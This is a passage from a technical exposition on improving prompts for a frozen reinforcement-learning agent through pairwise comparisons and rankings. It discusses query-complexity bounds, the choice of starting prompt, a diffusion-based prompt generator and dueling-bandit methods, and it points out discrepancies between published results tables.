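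The proof for $\kappa = 2$ uses at least $2^{d/8}$ bowls, about 120,000 for the cheetah's prompt, each with its lowest point at a different corner of a small box. Inside the box the bowls differ so little that the answers are close to coin tosses, so the program needs many to tell which bowl it is in. Candidates outside the box could be easier to compare. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, point out that the bound therefore doesn't directly apply to methods that can try any point.

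A person's wishes may also change during the session. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) allows the function to change after every comparison and counts the shortfall of every candidate shown. For convex functions, its method's average shortfall relative to the best fixed choice shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ comparisons, so halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons.

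A one-bit answer gives little information about the gradient. Each gradient estimate uses one random direction and one answer, and its length is $d/(2\gamma\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the distance from the centre to each candidate and $\gamma$ measures how strongly answers depend on small differences. With $d = 135$, $\delta = 0.1$ and the Bradley-Terry model, for which $\gamma = 1/2$, every estimate has a length of 1,350, however small the true gradient is. Only averaging over many answers reduces this to the right size.

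#### When the ranker makes none

With exact comparisons, Richtárik and Mahran determine almost exactly how the cost grows for smooth convex functions, which have no poor local optima. Let $R$ be an upper limit on the distance to the best point, $\varepsilon$ the shortfall that the user will accept, and $A = LR^2/\varepsilon$. For $A \ge 32$, the number of comparisons needed in the worst case is, up to logarithms, proportional to

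$$d\,\min\{d, \sqrt A\}$$

In each round, the method estimates the downhill direction and searches along it. It then reuses what it learned in earlier rounds by searching the plane through the starting point, the new point and the sum of all the directions so far. This improves on earlier comparison methods, which needed a number of comparisons proportional to $dA$ or $d^2$.

We can infer very little about a budget of 20 from the growth rate. When $A = 32$, the goal is to reduce the shortfall to a sixteenth of its largest possible starting value. The exact form of the lower bound is $\tfrac{d}{8192}\min\{d,\sqrt A\}$, which is 0.09 comparisons for the cheetah's prompt. The method runs for 57 rounds and uses 2,949 comparisons in each to estimate the direction, about 168,000 in total. If every direction and every search were exact, eight rounds would be enough. A large change therefore doesn't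 require many directions, but estimating each one accurately in 135 dimensions takes many comparisons.

Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, calculated the price of a single direction. They prove that, whatever comparisons a program makes, after $t$ answers there can still be two possible directions that fit all of them and lie more than

$$2^{-(t+1)/(d-1)} \text{ radians}$$

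apart. For 20 comparisons and 135 numbers, this is 51 degrees. Their own method repeatedly picks a plane through the current prompt and narrows down, by halving an angle, the direction in that plane in which the prompt gets neither better nor worse. After finding 134 such directions at right angles to one another, it takes the one remaining direction as the gradient, and one more comparison shows which way is up. The table gives the number of comparisons for an error of about 6 degrees.

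| How the program finds the direction | Comparisons for 135 numbers |
|---|---|
| Minimum for any method, in the worst case | 223 |
| Scheinberg and Xiong's method, guaranteed | at most 1,743 |
| Averaging separate random pairs, typical | about 21,000 |

Averaging is better for finding rough directions. Scheinberg and Xiong's precise method needs 1,207 comparisons to guarantee a downhill fraction of just 0.29, while averaging typically reaches that fraction with 20. The precise method also compares the current prompt with very slightly altered copies. In the round bowl, the alteration has to be about a thousandth of the distance to the ideal prompt, so a person would see two identical clips.

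Functions with kinks can take more queries to minimise. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, proves that minimising a convex function that may have kinks takes on the order of $d^2/\log d$ queries in the worst case, even if every query returns the function's exact value. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it. Two values determine a comparison, so a method that sees only comparisons can't do fundamentally better. The result applies to methods that make no random choices, and it requires extreme accuracy, within about $10^{-7}/\sqrt d$ of the minimum value. It doesn't give a query count for the cheetah, but it is a reason not to assume that the rates for smooth functions carry over to an agent whose network has kinks.

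### How much information the answers contain

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. Twenty comparisons carry at most 20 bits, enough to pick one prompt out of about a million. Deciding whether each of the 135 numbers should go up or down would take 135 bits.

A full ranking of fifteen items has $15!$ possible answers, so it carries up to $\log_2 15! \approx 40.25$ bits. Twenty rankings carry up to 805 bits, or about 6 bits for each number in the prompt. In principle, this is enough for the program to set every number to one of about 60 levels.

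The averaging method falls far short of this, partly because of the queries it uses. Fifteen candidates have only 14 independent differences between them, so on a straight slope one ranking tests 14 of the 135 directions, and testing them all once takes ten rankings. Twenty comparisons test only 20 directions. All of these tests are close to the current prompt, so the answers reflect the slope there and may have little to do with a good prompt further away.

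The method also discards information, because it reduces each ranking to a single average, takes a step, and never uses that ranking again. In the round bowl, every comparison shows that the ideal prompt is closer to the winner than to the loser, which rules out everything on the loser's side of the plane halfway between them. Twenty full rankings give 2,100 such planes, though many are redundant. A program that kept them all could look for the region consistent with every comparison and choose its next candidates to cut that region in half.

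That method depends on $f$ being shaped like a round bowl. If the bowl is stretched, the ideal prompt can lie on the loser's side, and the method would rule it out. Cutting methods for general convex functions avoid this by estimating the gradient direction first, which has the drawback already described. The averaging method is wasteful, but it makes few assumptions about $f$.

### Flat regions and local optima

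These calculations help only if each step from the starting prompt to a good one is an improvement. Hu and colleagues report that searches from random prompts end with worse results than searches from better ones. Their experiment doesn't show whether the searches from random prompts needed more rankings or had reached prompts that no small change would improve.

An error-free ranker can order prompts correctly even on a gentle slope. Scheinberg and Xiong give three functions that put the points in the same order and so produce the same answer to every comparison, although one is smooth away from its lowest point, one is non-convex and one has a jump. Their theorems exclude only true plateaus, where different prompts tie. If a slope is too gentle for a person to see a difference between prompts, it also acts as a plateau.

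The Bayesian account of prompting gives a reason to expect such regions. An agent that is already confident about its task needs a lot of contrary evidence before its behaviour changes. Suppose for simplicity that the cheetah considers only two speeds, 1.2 and 2, and that its actual speed is their average, weighted by how probable each one seems. Let $x$ run from 0 at the starting prompt to 1 at a good one, and let the evidence for the higher speed grow steadily along the way. The weight on the higher speed is then an S-shaped curve, for example

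$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(x - 1/2)}}$$

Moving from $x = 0$ to $0.1$ raises the speed by 0.0002 metres per second, while moving from $x = 0.5$ to $0.6$ raises it by 0.3. At the start, the person would see fifteen identical clips and could only guess.

A simulated ranker could still detect the difference, but its rankings would probably depend more on the effort penalty. Reducing one torque from 0.5 to 0.49 lowers that penalty enough to raise the reward by 0.0005 per step, about twice as much as the gain in speed does. The rankings would therefore favour prompts that make the cheetah use less torque while running at 1.2.

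The search may also get stuck in a local optimum. A prompt halfway between two recordings may combine the forward velocity of one with joint movements that fit the other. If the agent stumbles on this mixture, the halfway prompt is worse than both recordings. A search that follows the rankings will then turn back toward the poor prompt it started from, and further queries will only bring it closer to that prompt.

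Scattering the candidates more widely could in theory get one of them across the dip, but this works badly in many dimensions. Of fifteen random candidates, the one that goes furthest in a given direction typically moves $1.7\mu$ along it, so crossing a dip of width 1 requires $\mu \approx 0.58$. A typical candidate then lies $0.58\sqrt{135} \approx 6.7$ from the current prompt, with almost all of that distance perpendicular to the given direction. The candidate that crosses the dip would probably be useless for other reasons, and the person would rank it last.

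### Limits of the budget and limits of the method

A simple count shows how much of the difficulty comes from the budget. Suppose the ideal prompt could be anywhere within a distance $D$ of the starting prompt, with all positions equally likely. After $b$ bits of answers, a program can end at no more than $2^b$ different prompts. For at least half of the possible ideal prompts to lie within a distance $sD$ of one of these, the small balls around them have to fill half of the large one. Volume grows with the 135th power of the radius, so

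$$2^b s^{135} \ge \tfrac12, \qquad s \ge 2^{-(b+1)/135}$$

This limit holds for every method and every shape of $f$. The next table compares it with the performance of the averaging method on a round bowl, using the best step size in every round.

| Budget | Least distance any method can leave | Distance that averaging leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 comparisons | 90% | 95% |
| 20 rankings of fifteen | 1.6% | 41% |

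With 20 comparisons, even a perfect algorithm would leave the prompt almost where it started. With 20 full rankings, most of the remaining distance is due to the method rather than the number of queries. The limit of 1.6% may not be attainable, since it requires every possible order to be equally likely given the information the program already has. But a method that reuses earlier rankings might close some of the large gap between 41% and 1.6%.

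Flat regions and local optima are limits of local search. More rankings of nearby candidates wouldn't remove them, although candidates from elsewhere might.

How far a given number of queries can move a prompt depends on how much information the program starts with. The count above assumes that it starts with only the distance. If it had one prompt for each of the 30 speeds the person can tell apart, arranged in order, it would need only $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits. She could then find the right prompt with five comparisons, each showing whether the speed she wants is in the upper or lower half of those that remain.

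## Choosing the starting prompt

How much the prompt has to be improved through rankings depends on the starting prompt. Hu and colleagues observe that it is hard to change a prompt substantially with limited ranking queries. To test how much the starting prompt matters, they repeated the cheetah's speed task with starting prompts of three different qualities.

### Three starting prompts and three sets of recordings

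Hu and colleagues took the starting prompts from a replay buffer, the record of every run another agent made while learning the task by trial and error. Because that agent grew more skilled as it trained, they used the last 256 trajectories as the expert set, 256 from the middle as the medium set and the first 256 as the random set. They cut prompts of five time steps from each set, and also used each set as the stored data for the offline ranking, which sorts candidates by prediction error. They tested all nine combinations of prompt and data with three seeds each, and fine-tuned all the pretrained agent's weights under the same nine conditions.

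| Stored data | Prompt tuning from expert | from medium | from random | Full fine-tuning with expert prompt | with medium | with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −42.1 | −42.7 | −49.9 | −42.7 | −42.6 | −49.7 |
| Medium | −41.4 | −42.9 | −50.3 | −48.1 | −53.9 | −50.0 |
| Random | −41.2 | −42.1 | −50.4 | −51.0 | −55.3 | −61.4 |

Prompt tuning ended at about −42 when it started from an expert prompt, −43 from a medium one and −50 from a random one. The random prompt clearly led to a worse result, but the expert and medium results are too close to tell apart because the medium results vary by about 6 points between seeds.

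Full fine-tuning depended more on the data than prompt tuning did. Averaged over the three prompts, replacing the expert recordings with random ones lowered full fine-tuning's score by 11 points but did not lower prompt tuning's. Hu and colleagues say that prompt tuning from a random prompt beats full fine-tuning in most settings. When both methods started from the random prompt, prompt tuning won clearly with the random data and lost by 0.2 and 0.3 points with the other two datasets.

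The choice of recordings made surprisingly little difference to prompt tuning. An expert prompt tuned with clumsy recordings scored −41.2, slightly better than with expert recordings, even though ranking candidates against clumsy recordings favours prompts that make the agent move clumsily. The search may have changed the expert prompts so little that its direction hardly mattered.

The experiment didn't vary the number of queries, so the query limit may not have caused the worse result. In their later paper, Hu, Zhao and colleagues instead blame local search, which they say can settle on a poor prompt near a random start. A simple way to test the two explanations would have been to continue the search from the random prompts for several times as many rounds.

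The experiments also didn't test the situation of the person with the cheetah, who has a skilled run at the wrong speed. All three kinds of prompt they tested, including the clumsy ones, came from runs at the right task. The ranking also used recordings of the target task, so anyone with the expert set could have taken an expert prompt from it instead of starting with a bad one.

### Two tables that disagree

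Hu, Zhao and colleagues printed the experiment again in 2024, and said that they had kept the earlier settings and the offline ranking. The results from expert prompts are the same in both papers. The others are not:

| Stored data | Medium start, 2023 | Random start, 2023 | Medium start, 2024 | Random start, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −42.7 ± 6.3 | −49.9 ± 1.6 | −49.9 ± 1.6 | −89.2 ± 5.8 |
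| Medium | −42.9 ± 5.6 | −50.3 ± 1.9 | −50.3 ± 1.9 | −90.3 ± 5.3 |
| Random | −42.1 ± 6.3 | −50.4 ± 1.9 | −50.4 ± 1.9 | −90.4 ± 4.8 |

The results labelled medium in the 2024 paper are identical to those labelled random in 2023, including the spreads. The 2024 paper omits the medium results from 2023 and reports new random results, but doesn't mention any of these changes. A short 2025 summary by Hu, Zhao and colleagues repeats the claim that ordinary prompt tuning depends on its starting prompt, but gives no figures.

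The disagreement matters because the two tables give very different answers about how much of a bad start the rankings can repair. According to the 2024 paper, a random prompt scores −127.7 before any tuning and an expert prompt −43.5, a gap of 84.2 points. With expert recordings, the share of this gap that tuning closes is

$$\frac{127.7 - 89.2}{84.2} \approx 46\% \ \text{ (2024)}, \qquad \frac{127.7 - 49.9}{84.2} \approx 92\% \ \text{ (2023)}$$

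If 92% is right, the starting prompt matters little. Someone who tuned a clumsy recording by ranking would end up only about 8 points behind someone who started with an expert's. If 46% is right, tuning closes less than half of that gap, and finding a better starting prompt would help more than all the rankings combined.

Both tables may be right. Hu, Zhao and colleagues may have drawn new, worse random prompts in 2024 and relabelled the old random ones as medium. The untuned score of −127.7 would then belong to the new prompts, and the 92% would have been calculated from the untuned score of one set and the tuned score of another. Nobody reported an untuned score for the 2023 random prompts. If it was already about −52, tuning raised it by about 2 points, much as it did for the expert prompts. This would also explain why the recordings made no difference.

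The 46% figure is safer because both of the values used to calculate it come from the same paper. It is still an optimistic forecast for a person with ten rankings, since the program had at least 20 complete orderings of fifteen candidates and made no mistakes.

### Why a clumsy recording can be a poor prompt

Prompt quality matters most in the speed task. Hu, Zhao and colleagues also give untuned scores for the other three tasks, and the last column below shows how much of an expert prompt's benefit a random prompt provides.

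| Task | No prompt | Random prompt | Expert prompt | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-dir | −46.2 | 935.3 | 934.6 | 100% |
| reach-v2 | 264.1 | 457.2 | 469.8 | 94% |
| Ant-dir | 110.5 | 278.7 | 420.2 | 54% |
| Cheetah-vel | −146.6 | −127.7 | −43.5 | 18% |

In Cheetah-dir the agent only has to tell forwards from backwards, and a clumsy run is apparently enough for that. An ablation on this task would probably have shown that the starting prompt makes no difference.

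In the speed task, the target speed can be worked out even from a clumsy run. The return-to-go changes at each step by the reward for that step, and the reward depends on how far the cheetah's speed is from the target. Suppose the prompt shows a speed of 0.1 metres per second, torques with an effort penalty of 0.1 points, and a return-to-go that goes from −200 to −198. The reward for that step was −2, so the penalty for the wrong speed must be 1.9 points. Since all the targets are positive, the target is 2 metres per second.

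An ideal Bayesian predictor would do this sum and run at a speed of 2. The frozen agent evidently doesn't, perhaps because the prompts in its training usually showed the right speed in the state. A starting prompt therefore has to identify the task in a form the agent has learned to use.

In *Prompt Tuning Decision Transformers with Structured and Scalable Bandits*, Rietz, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking method independently, running the agent 250 times per task. That would allow only sixteen rankings at fifteen runs each. On speeds the cheetah hadn't trained for, the method raised the average return from −64.8 to −59.9, with spreads of more than 30. They suspect the method relies too much on the prompt it happens to start from.

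This was easier to see with a simple agent that moves a point to a goal on a flat surface. A hill-climbing search, which adds noise to the prompt and keeps improvements, found better prompts only near its first one. The ranking method moved towards the goal, but it sometimes went past it and produced prompts unlike any recording. Both searches started from prompts cut at random from expert recordings of the right task, so even an expert recording doesn't guarantee a good starting prompt.

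### Shorter and longer prompts

A shorter prompt has fewer numbers to adjust, so each ranking should be more useful. Hu and colleagues compared prompts of two, five and ten time steps, all cut from good recordings. The table gives averages over the four tasks, along with the downhill fraction for a complete ranking of fifteen on a straight slope.

| Time steps | Numbers in the speed task | Downhill fraction | Untuned return | Tuned return | Gain |
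|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 0.44 | 438.4 | 443.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 135 | 0.29 | 445.3 | 450.6 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 270 | 0.21 | 434.8 | 439.2 | 4.4 |

The gain hardly changes with prompt length, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the method isn't overly sensitive to how many numbers it tunes. That may be true, but these prompts were already good, and a search with 5 points to gain may finish in time in 270 dimensions as well as in 54. The theory predicts that length matters when the starting prompt is far from the best one, and testing that would have required random starting prompts.

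Prompt length affected the return more than tuning did. On Ant-dir, lengthening the prompt from five steps to ten lowered the untuned return from 420.2 to 388.8, and tuning the longer prompt recovered less than 5 of those 31 points. Trying a few lengths of the same recording is therefore an easy first step, since it needs only one run per length and a single query to compare them.

### Generating a prompt from noise

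Hu, Zhao and colleagues gave up local search and trained a network to write the prompt. Their Prompt Diffuser is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It learns by removing noise from real prompts. The program takes a real prompt $x^0$, made up of states, actions and rewards, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\; x^0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon$$

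The number $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the noise level $k$ rises. A three-layer network estimates the noise from the noisy prompt, $k$, and a condition $y$ containing the returns-to-go and time-step positions. Training reduces the squared error of this estimate, $L_{DM}$. To generate a new prompt, the program starts from pure noise and gradually removes the estimated noise.

The rewards in $x^0$ don't appear in the finished prompt, which contains returns-to-go instead. Hu, Zhao and colleagues include the rewards to help the network learn how states, actions and rewards are related. Adding independent noise to a recording breaks these relationships, so a generator has an advantage over this method.

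With $L_{DM}$ alone, the generated prompts are only about as good as the ones in the data. A second error, $L_{DT}$, is the offline ranking's prediction error, calculated with the generated prompt. The gradient of this error runs back through the frozen agent and all the steps of noise removal. The two gradients, $g_{DM}$ and $g_{DT}$, can pull in opposite directions, so the update is

$$g = \begin{cases} g_{DM} + \lambda\, g_{DT} & \text{if } g_{DM}\cdot g_{DT} \ge 0 \\ g_{DM} + \lambda\,\mathrm{Proj}(g_{DT}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

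where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second error and $\mathrm{Proj}$ keeps only the part of $g_{DT}$ at right angles to the directions that matter for $L_{DM}$. In tests on all four tasks, simply adding the two gradients gave worse results than using the projection.

The network trains first on prompts from the training tasks and then on prompts from the target task. The second stage takes 20 rounds of 100 steps, with 32 examples in each step.

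#### What the generator gained

The last column shows a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older type of generator that Hu, Zhao and colleagues trained with the same second error.

| Task | Tuning by ranking | Prompt Diffuser | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-dir | 941.5 ± 3.2 | 945.3 ± 7.2 | 927.2 ± 6.5 |
| Cheetah-vel | −39.5 ± 3.7 | −35.3 ± 2.4 | −47.3 ± 2.1 |
| Ant-dir | 427.9 ± 4.3 | 432.1 ± 6.7 | 383.5 ± 9.8 |
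| reach-v2 | 472.5 ± 29.0 | 555.7 ± 6.8 | 511.5 ± 8.8 |
| Average | 450.3 | 474.4 | 443.7 |

Prompt Diffuser averages 24 points higher than tuning by ranking, but 87% of the improvement comes from the reaching task. On each of the other three tasks it gains about 4 points, which is similar to the spreads.

The comparison on reaching may be unfair. The score for tuning by ranking comes from 2023, when the agent trained on 15 reaching tasks. The 2024 paper lists 45 training tasks in one place and 15 in another. If Prompt Diffuser used an agent trained on 45, some of its gain comes from the better agent. The VAE also did well on reaching, although it did worse than an untuned expert prompt on everything else. That is consistent with a better agent, but generators may simply suit the reaching task.

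On the speed task, Prompt Diffuser scored between −32.5 and −34.4 for every combination of prompt quality and data quality. This stability is plausible because Prompt Diffuser always starts from noise, so a bad recording can affect the result only through the condition and the training data. Even when the prompts and data from the target task were all poor, the network had already learned from the training tasks what good prompts look like.

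These figures also need some caution because the nine combinations have only six distinct results. Three combinations share the result −33.5 ± 2.0, and two share −34.2 ± 2.8. These matches are unlikely to be due to chance, since both the means and the spreads agree.

The generator worked best with five-step prompts. It scored −41.2 with two steps, −40.3 with ten and −45.3 with forty. Using more noise-removal steps raised the score for the longest prompts to −43.2, so they had scored lower partly because they were harder to generate.

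#### What it needs

Prompt Diffuser doesn't use rankings, but it needs prompts from many training tasks, recordings of the target task, and access to the frozen agent's internals to calculate gradients. It also has about 170,000 weights to train, compared with 135 numbers in the cheetah's prompt. According to the 2024 paper, the frozen agent has 13.7 million weights, so the trained weights equal 1.24% of it. The 2023 paper implies an agent of half a million weights, in which case they would equal a third.

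The person with the cheetah has no recordings at 2 metres per second, so she couldn't carry out the second stage of training. She might still use a generator trained only on the other speeds, which could produce fifteen plausible prompts for her to rank. These would probably vary more in speed than prompts made by adding random noise to joint angles. Hu, Zhao and colleagues didn't try this combination.

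The paper also tests the generator without any data from the target task, on ant directions outside the trained range. The generator scored 329.2, compared with 52.7 for the agent without a prompt and 546.8 for the generator with target data. The paper doesn't explain how the generator's prompts could indicate which way the ant should go. Perhaps they mainly helped the ant walk properly.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues say that Prompt Diffuser may struggle to produce prompts very different from its training data. We would expect this, because $L_{DM}$ rewards prompts that resemble the data. They also cite a theorem that limits how far the generated prompts can differ from the data on average, in total variation distance:

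$$TV \le C_1\,\frac{d^2 \log^3 N}{\sqrt N}$$

where $N$ is the number of noise-removal steps and $C_1$ is a constant. For $d = 135$ and the 100 steps in their settings, the fraction is about 178,000. The distance can never exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing here unless $C_1$ is extremely small. The generator may stay close to its data in practice, but that is something to test for each agent.

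### Where to get a better start

The simplest source of a starting prompt is a demonstration of the right behaviour, even an imperfect one. In the 2023 results, a medium-quality recording did as well as an expert one after tuning, but in the 2024 table it scored 8 points lower. The recording has to contain the same robot's states and torques, so a video isn't enough. A person who can't control the cheetah would need another controller to produce the recording.

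Someone who can describe the task may not need a recording. Zhao and colleagues trained an agent that turns a text description into a starting task vector and then keeps adjusting the vector during the run. *LLM-Driven Policy Diffusion* (2025) uses both text, to describe the task, and a recorded trajectory, to show how the environment behaves. Both agents need special training, so neither method works on an ordinary agent that is already frozen.

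Developers can also learn a starting prompt from the training tasks. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposed Prompt Decision Transformer for Efficient Unseen Task Generalization*, wrote the prompt for each training task $k$ as a product, entry by entry, of a shared part $P_c$ and a part of its own:

$$P^\ast_k = P_c \circ P_k$$

For a new task, they started from the shared part and trained it further on one recorded trajectory. On unseen speeds, this gave a return of −30.7, compared with −37.8 for their version of Prompt-DT. In a separate test without any adaptation, the shared part scored −167.8, worse than an agent with no prompt, so a good starting point for training can still perform badly when used as a prompt without further training.

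This is less useful for ranking, because the person would have to start by comparing clips of a cheetah that runs badly. The method also adjusts 1.42 million numbers using gradients, about ten thousand times as many as the cheetah's prompt contains. The learned start gave no protection against bad data. When Zheng and colleagues adapted it with recordings of clumsy behavior, the return fell to −935.7.

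For the cheetah, the best source of a starting prompt is probably the agent's own training data, which includes recordings at 35 speeds between 0 and 3 metres per second. If the speeds are spread at random over this range, the closest one is on average about 0.04 metres per second from the speed she wants, compared with 0.8 for the recording she started with. Under the choice model used earlier, she would prefer a perfect run to one that is off by 0.04 in only 60% of comparisons, so once she has found the right recording, she would hardly see any improvement from further tuning.

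## Choosing among ready-made prompts instead of adjusting one

Every recording in the cheetah's training data can supply a prompt, so the person could pick the recording whose run she likes best instead of adjusting one prompt. The candidates don't have to be similar, so a single answer can move the search from a run at 1.2 metres per second to one at 2.4.

### What 20 comparisons can cover

Finding the best of $K$ candidates takes $K-1$ error-free comparisons, so 20 comparisons cover 21 candidates. If these are recordings with speeds evenly spaced from 0 to 3 metres per second, the winner is within 0.075 metres per second of any preferred speed in that range. Spending the 20 comparisons on small adjustments would leave about 95% of the original gap on the round bowl, or 0.76 metres per second. If the user instead picks the best of fifteen runs in each query, each later query can show the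 previous winner with fourteen new candidates. Twenty queries then cover 281 candidates, but the user has to watch 300 runs.

The winner can't be better than the best candidate in the pool. If she wanted 3.5 metres per second, the search would end at 3, and more comparisons wouldn't help.

Mistakes shrink the pool considerably. Suppose that each of her judgements is right 75% of the time. If she compares the same two candidates five times and the majority decides, the better one wins with probability

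$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.75^k\,0.25^{5-k} \approx 0.90$$

Twenty queries then allow only four duels, enough for five candidates. The table is for a knock-out tournament with a random draw, with the smaller pools treated as random samples of the 21.

| Votes per duel | Duels decided correctly | Candidates covered | Chance that the best of these wins | Chance that the best of all 21 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
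| 1 | 75% | 21 | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 84% | 7 | 62% | 21% |
| 5 | 90% | 5 | 77% | 18% |

Repeated votes make each comparison more reliable, but they leave out so many candidates that the best of the 21 wins less often. They also help only if her errors are independent. If she mistakes a bouncy run for a fast one, she may well do so all five times.

Giving every duel the same number of votes is wasteful. People rarely misjudge a large difference, so one vote is enough to dismiss a poor candidate, and repeat votes should go to close contests between strong candidates.

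### Deciding which pair to show next

Dueling bandits are a mathematical model of this problem, in which the program can learn about the candidates, called "arms", only by comparing them in pairs. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, describe a user by a table of probabilities $p_{ij}$, the chance that she prefers candidate $i$ to candidate $j$. One candidate beats another if she prefers it more than half the time, and a candidate that beats every other is called the Condorcet winner. There may not be one, because a person who sometimes attends to speed and sometimes to smoothness can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The program then looks for a Copeland winner, a candidate that beats at least as many rivals as any other does.

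Thompson sampling is a way of choosing by lottery. The program draws a random guess from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true, so it tries an option roughly as often as that option seems likely to be the best. Wu and Liu's method holds two such lotteries in every round, one for each member of the pair:

1. For every pair, count how often each candidate has won. If $i$ has beaten $j$ $W_{ij}$ times, the belief about $p_{ij}$ is the distribution $\text{Beta}(W_{ij}+1,\, W_{ji}+1)$, which is flat at first and narrows as results come in.
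2. Calculate an optimistic value for each pair, $u_{ij} = W_{ij}/N_{ij} + \sqrt{\alpha \ln t / N_{ij}}$, where $N_{ij}$ is the number of duels between the two, $t$ is the round and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Count the rivals that each candidate would beat on these values, and keep only the candidates with the highest count.
3. Draw a random value of $p_{ij}$ from the belief about each pair. The remaining candidate that beats the most rivals in this draw becomes the champion.
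4. Draw new values for the champion's pairs. The challenger is the candidate with the best chance against the champion in this draw, leaving out any that have already clearly beaten it.
5. Show the two runs to the person, record her answer and start again.

If A has won three of its four duels with B, the belief about A's probability of beating B is $\text{Beta}(4,2)$, and a random draw from it favours A 81% of the time. The other draws favour B, and a candidate that has never met A is favoured over A in half of the draws for that pair.

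Wu and Liu explain the second step with an extreme case. Candidate 1 beats every other candidate, but only 50.1% of the time, while candidate 2 loses narrowly to candidate 1 and always beats the rest. Without the second step, the program could keep choosing candidate 2 as champion for a long time. Most users would be quite happy with candidate 2, and Wu and Liu grant that another definition of the winner may suit this case better.

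With 20 queries, the second step has almost no effect, so the lotteries determine nearly all the choices. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) set $\alpha = 1.2$ in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*. With this setting, a candidate's optimistic value in round 20 drops below one half only if the candidate has lost fifteen duels out of fifteen against the same rival.

The theoretical guarantee is of little use for so short a search. Wu and Liu prove that regret, the total amount by which the candidates shown fall short of the winner, grows no faster than $K^2 \log T$ over $T$ comparisons among $K$ candidates, or $K\log T + K^2 \log\log T$ if there is a Condorcet winner. With 21 candidates and 20 comparisons, $K^2 \log T$ is about 1,300, but regret can't exceed 20 on their scale.

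Regret is also the wrong measure for someone who cares only about the final choice. A duel between the winner and itself adds no regret, and Wu and Liu's method deliberately allows it, but the person would watch the same clip twice and the program would learn nothing. The version by Wu and colleagues excludes such duels. Near-ties also waste queries, since a person who can't tell two good runs apart can take either. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) notes that the basic method tends to explore all the potential winners, so its regret grows with their number.

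### Letting one answer count for many candidates

Twenty-one candidates form 210 pairs, and 20 comparisons can cover less than a tenth of them. The program can do better by giving each candidate a single score, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and estimating 21 scores instead of 210 probabilities. If A beats B and B beats C, it can then infer that A would probably beat C. This rules out circular preferences, which seems an acceptable limitation with so few comparisons. But the program still learns nothing about a candidate that has never been compared with another.

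It can learn about untested candidates if it predicts scores from features that candidates share. For the cheetah, the obvious feature is the speed $v$ in the recording. Suppose that the score falls with the squared distance from the wanted speed $v^\ast$:

$$u(v) = -(v - v^\ast)^2 = -v^2 + 2v^\ast v - (v^\ast)^2$$

This is a weighted sum of $v$ and $v^2$, and the only unknown is $v^\ast$. If she prefers the run at 2.4 to the run at 1.2, the speed she wants is probably above 1.8, which changes the predicted score of every recording in the pool. But the features have to be suitable. A program that used only $v$ could learn only that faster is better or that slower is better, and after this answer it would recommend 3 metres per second.

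Written prompts have no such obvious feature. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, use an embedding, a list of numbers with which a language model represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small neural network $h(x;\theta)$ predicts the score of the prompt with embedding $x$. After each answer, the program retrains the network's weights $\theta$ on all the answers so far by minimising

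$$-\sum_{\text{answers}} \log \sigma\big(h(x_{\text{winner}};\theta) - h(x_{\text{loser}};\theta)\big) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\lambda$ limits the size of the weights. One prompt in the next pair is the one with the highest predicted score. The other has the highest sum of predicted score and a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for prompts unlike those already compared. When Lin and colleagues chose the pairs at random instead, or removed the bonus, the results got worse.

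If the score is a weighted sum of $d$ features, the regret grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$, without the factor of $K^2$. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to people who answer late or never. Its bound grows in proportion to $M/\rho$, where $M$ is the longest wait the program allows, in rounds, and $\rho$ is the share of answers that arrive within that wait. With a wait of three rounds and half the answers missing, the bound is six times as large as with immediate answers.

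### Tests in which a program or a model judged

No human took part in Lin and colleagues' searches, despite the title of their paper. In the main experiment, they searched for an instruction for each of 30 simple language tasks, such as naming the opposite of a word. ChatGPT wrote the candidate instructions from five worked examples at a time. To compare two instructions, a program standing in for the user measured the accuracy $u$ of each on a set of test questions and chose the first with probability $\sigma(u_1 - u_2)$.

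This judge is surprisingly poor. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so even a perfect instruction would beat a useless one only $\sigma(1) = 73\%$ of the time, unless Lin and colleagues rescaled the accuracies first. A person who read the answers would notice such a difference far more reliably, but she would see only a few answers at a time, and those could be correct by luck even if the instruction was mediocre.

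The method did better on average than random search, a linear model and a version of double Thompson sampling with neural networks. The examples that Lin and colleagues print give an idea of how many comparisons it needed:

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Later accuracy (number of comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.45 | 0.45 (5), 0.70 (10) |
| Sorting words | 0.40 | 0.75 (30), 0.85 (60) |
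| Larger of two animals | 0.30 | 0.55 (60), 1.00 (120) |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.00 | 0.00 (60), 0.90 (120) |

Only one of these searches shows a clear improvement within 20 comparisons. The improvement can be very large, but with a judge this unreliable it may take many comparisons to appear.

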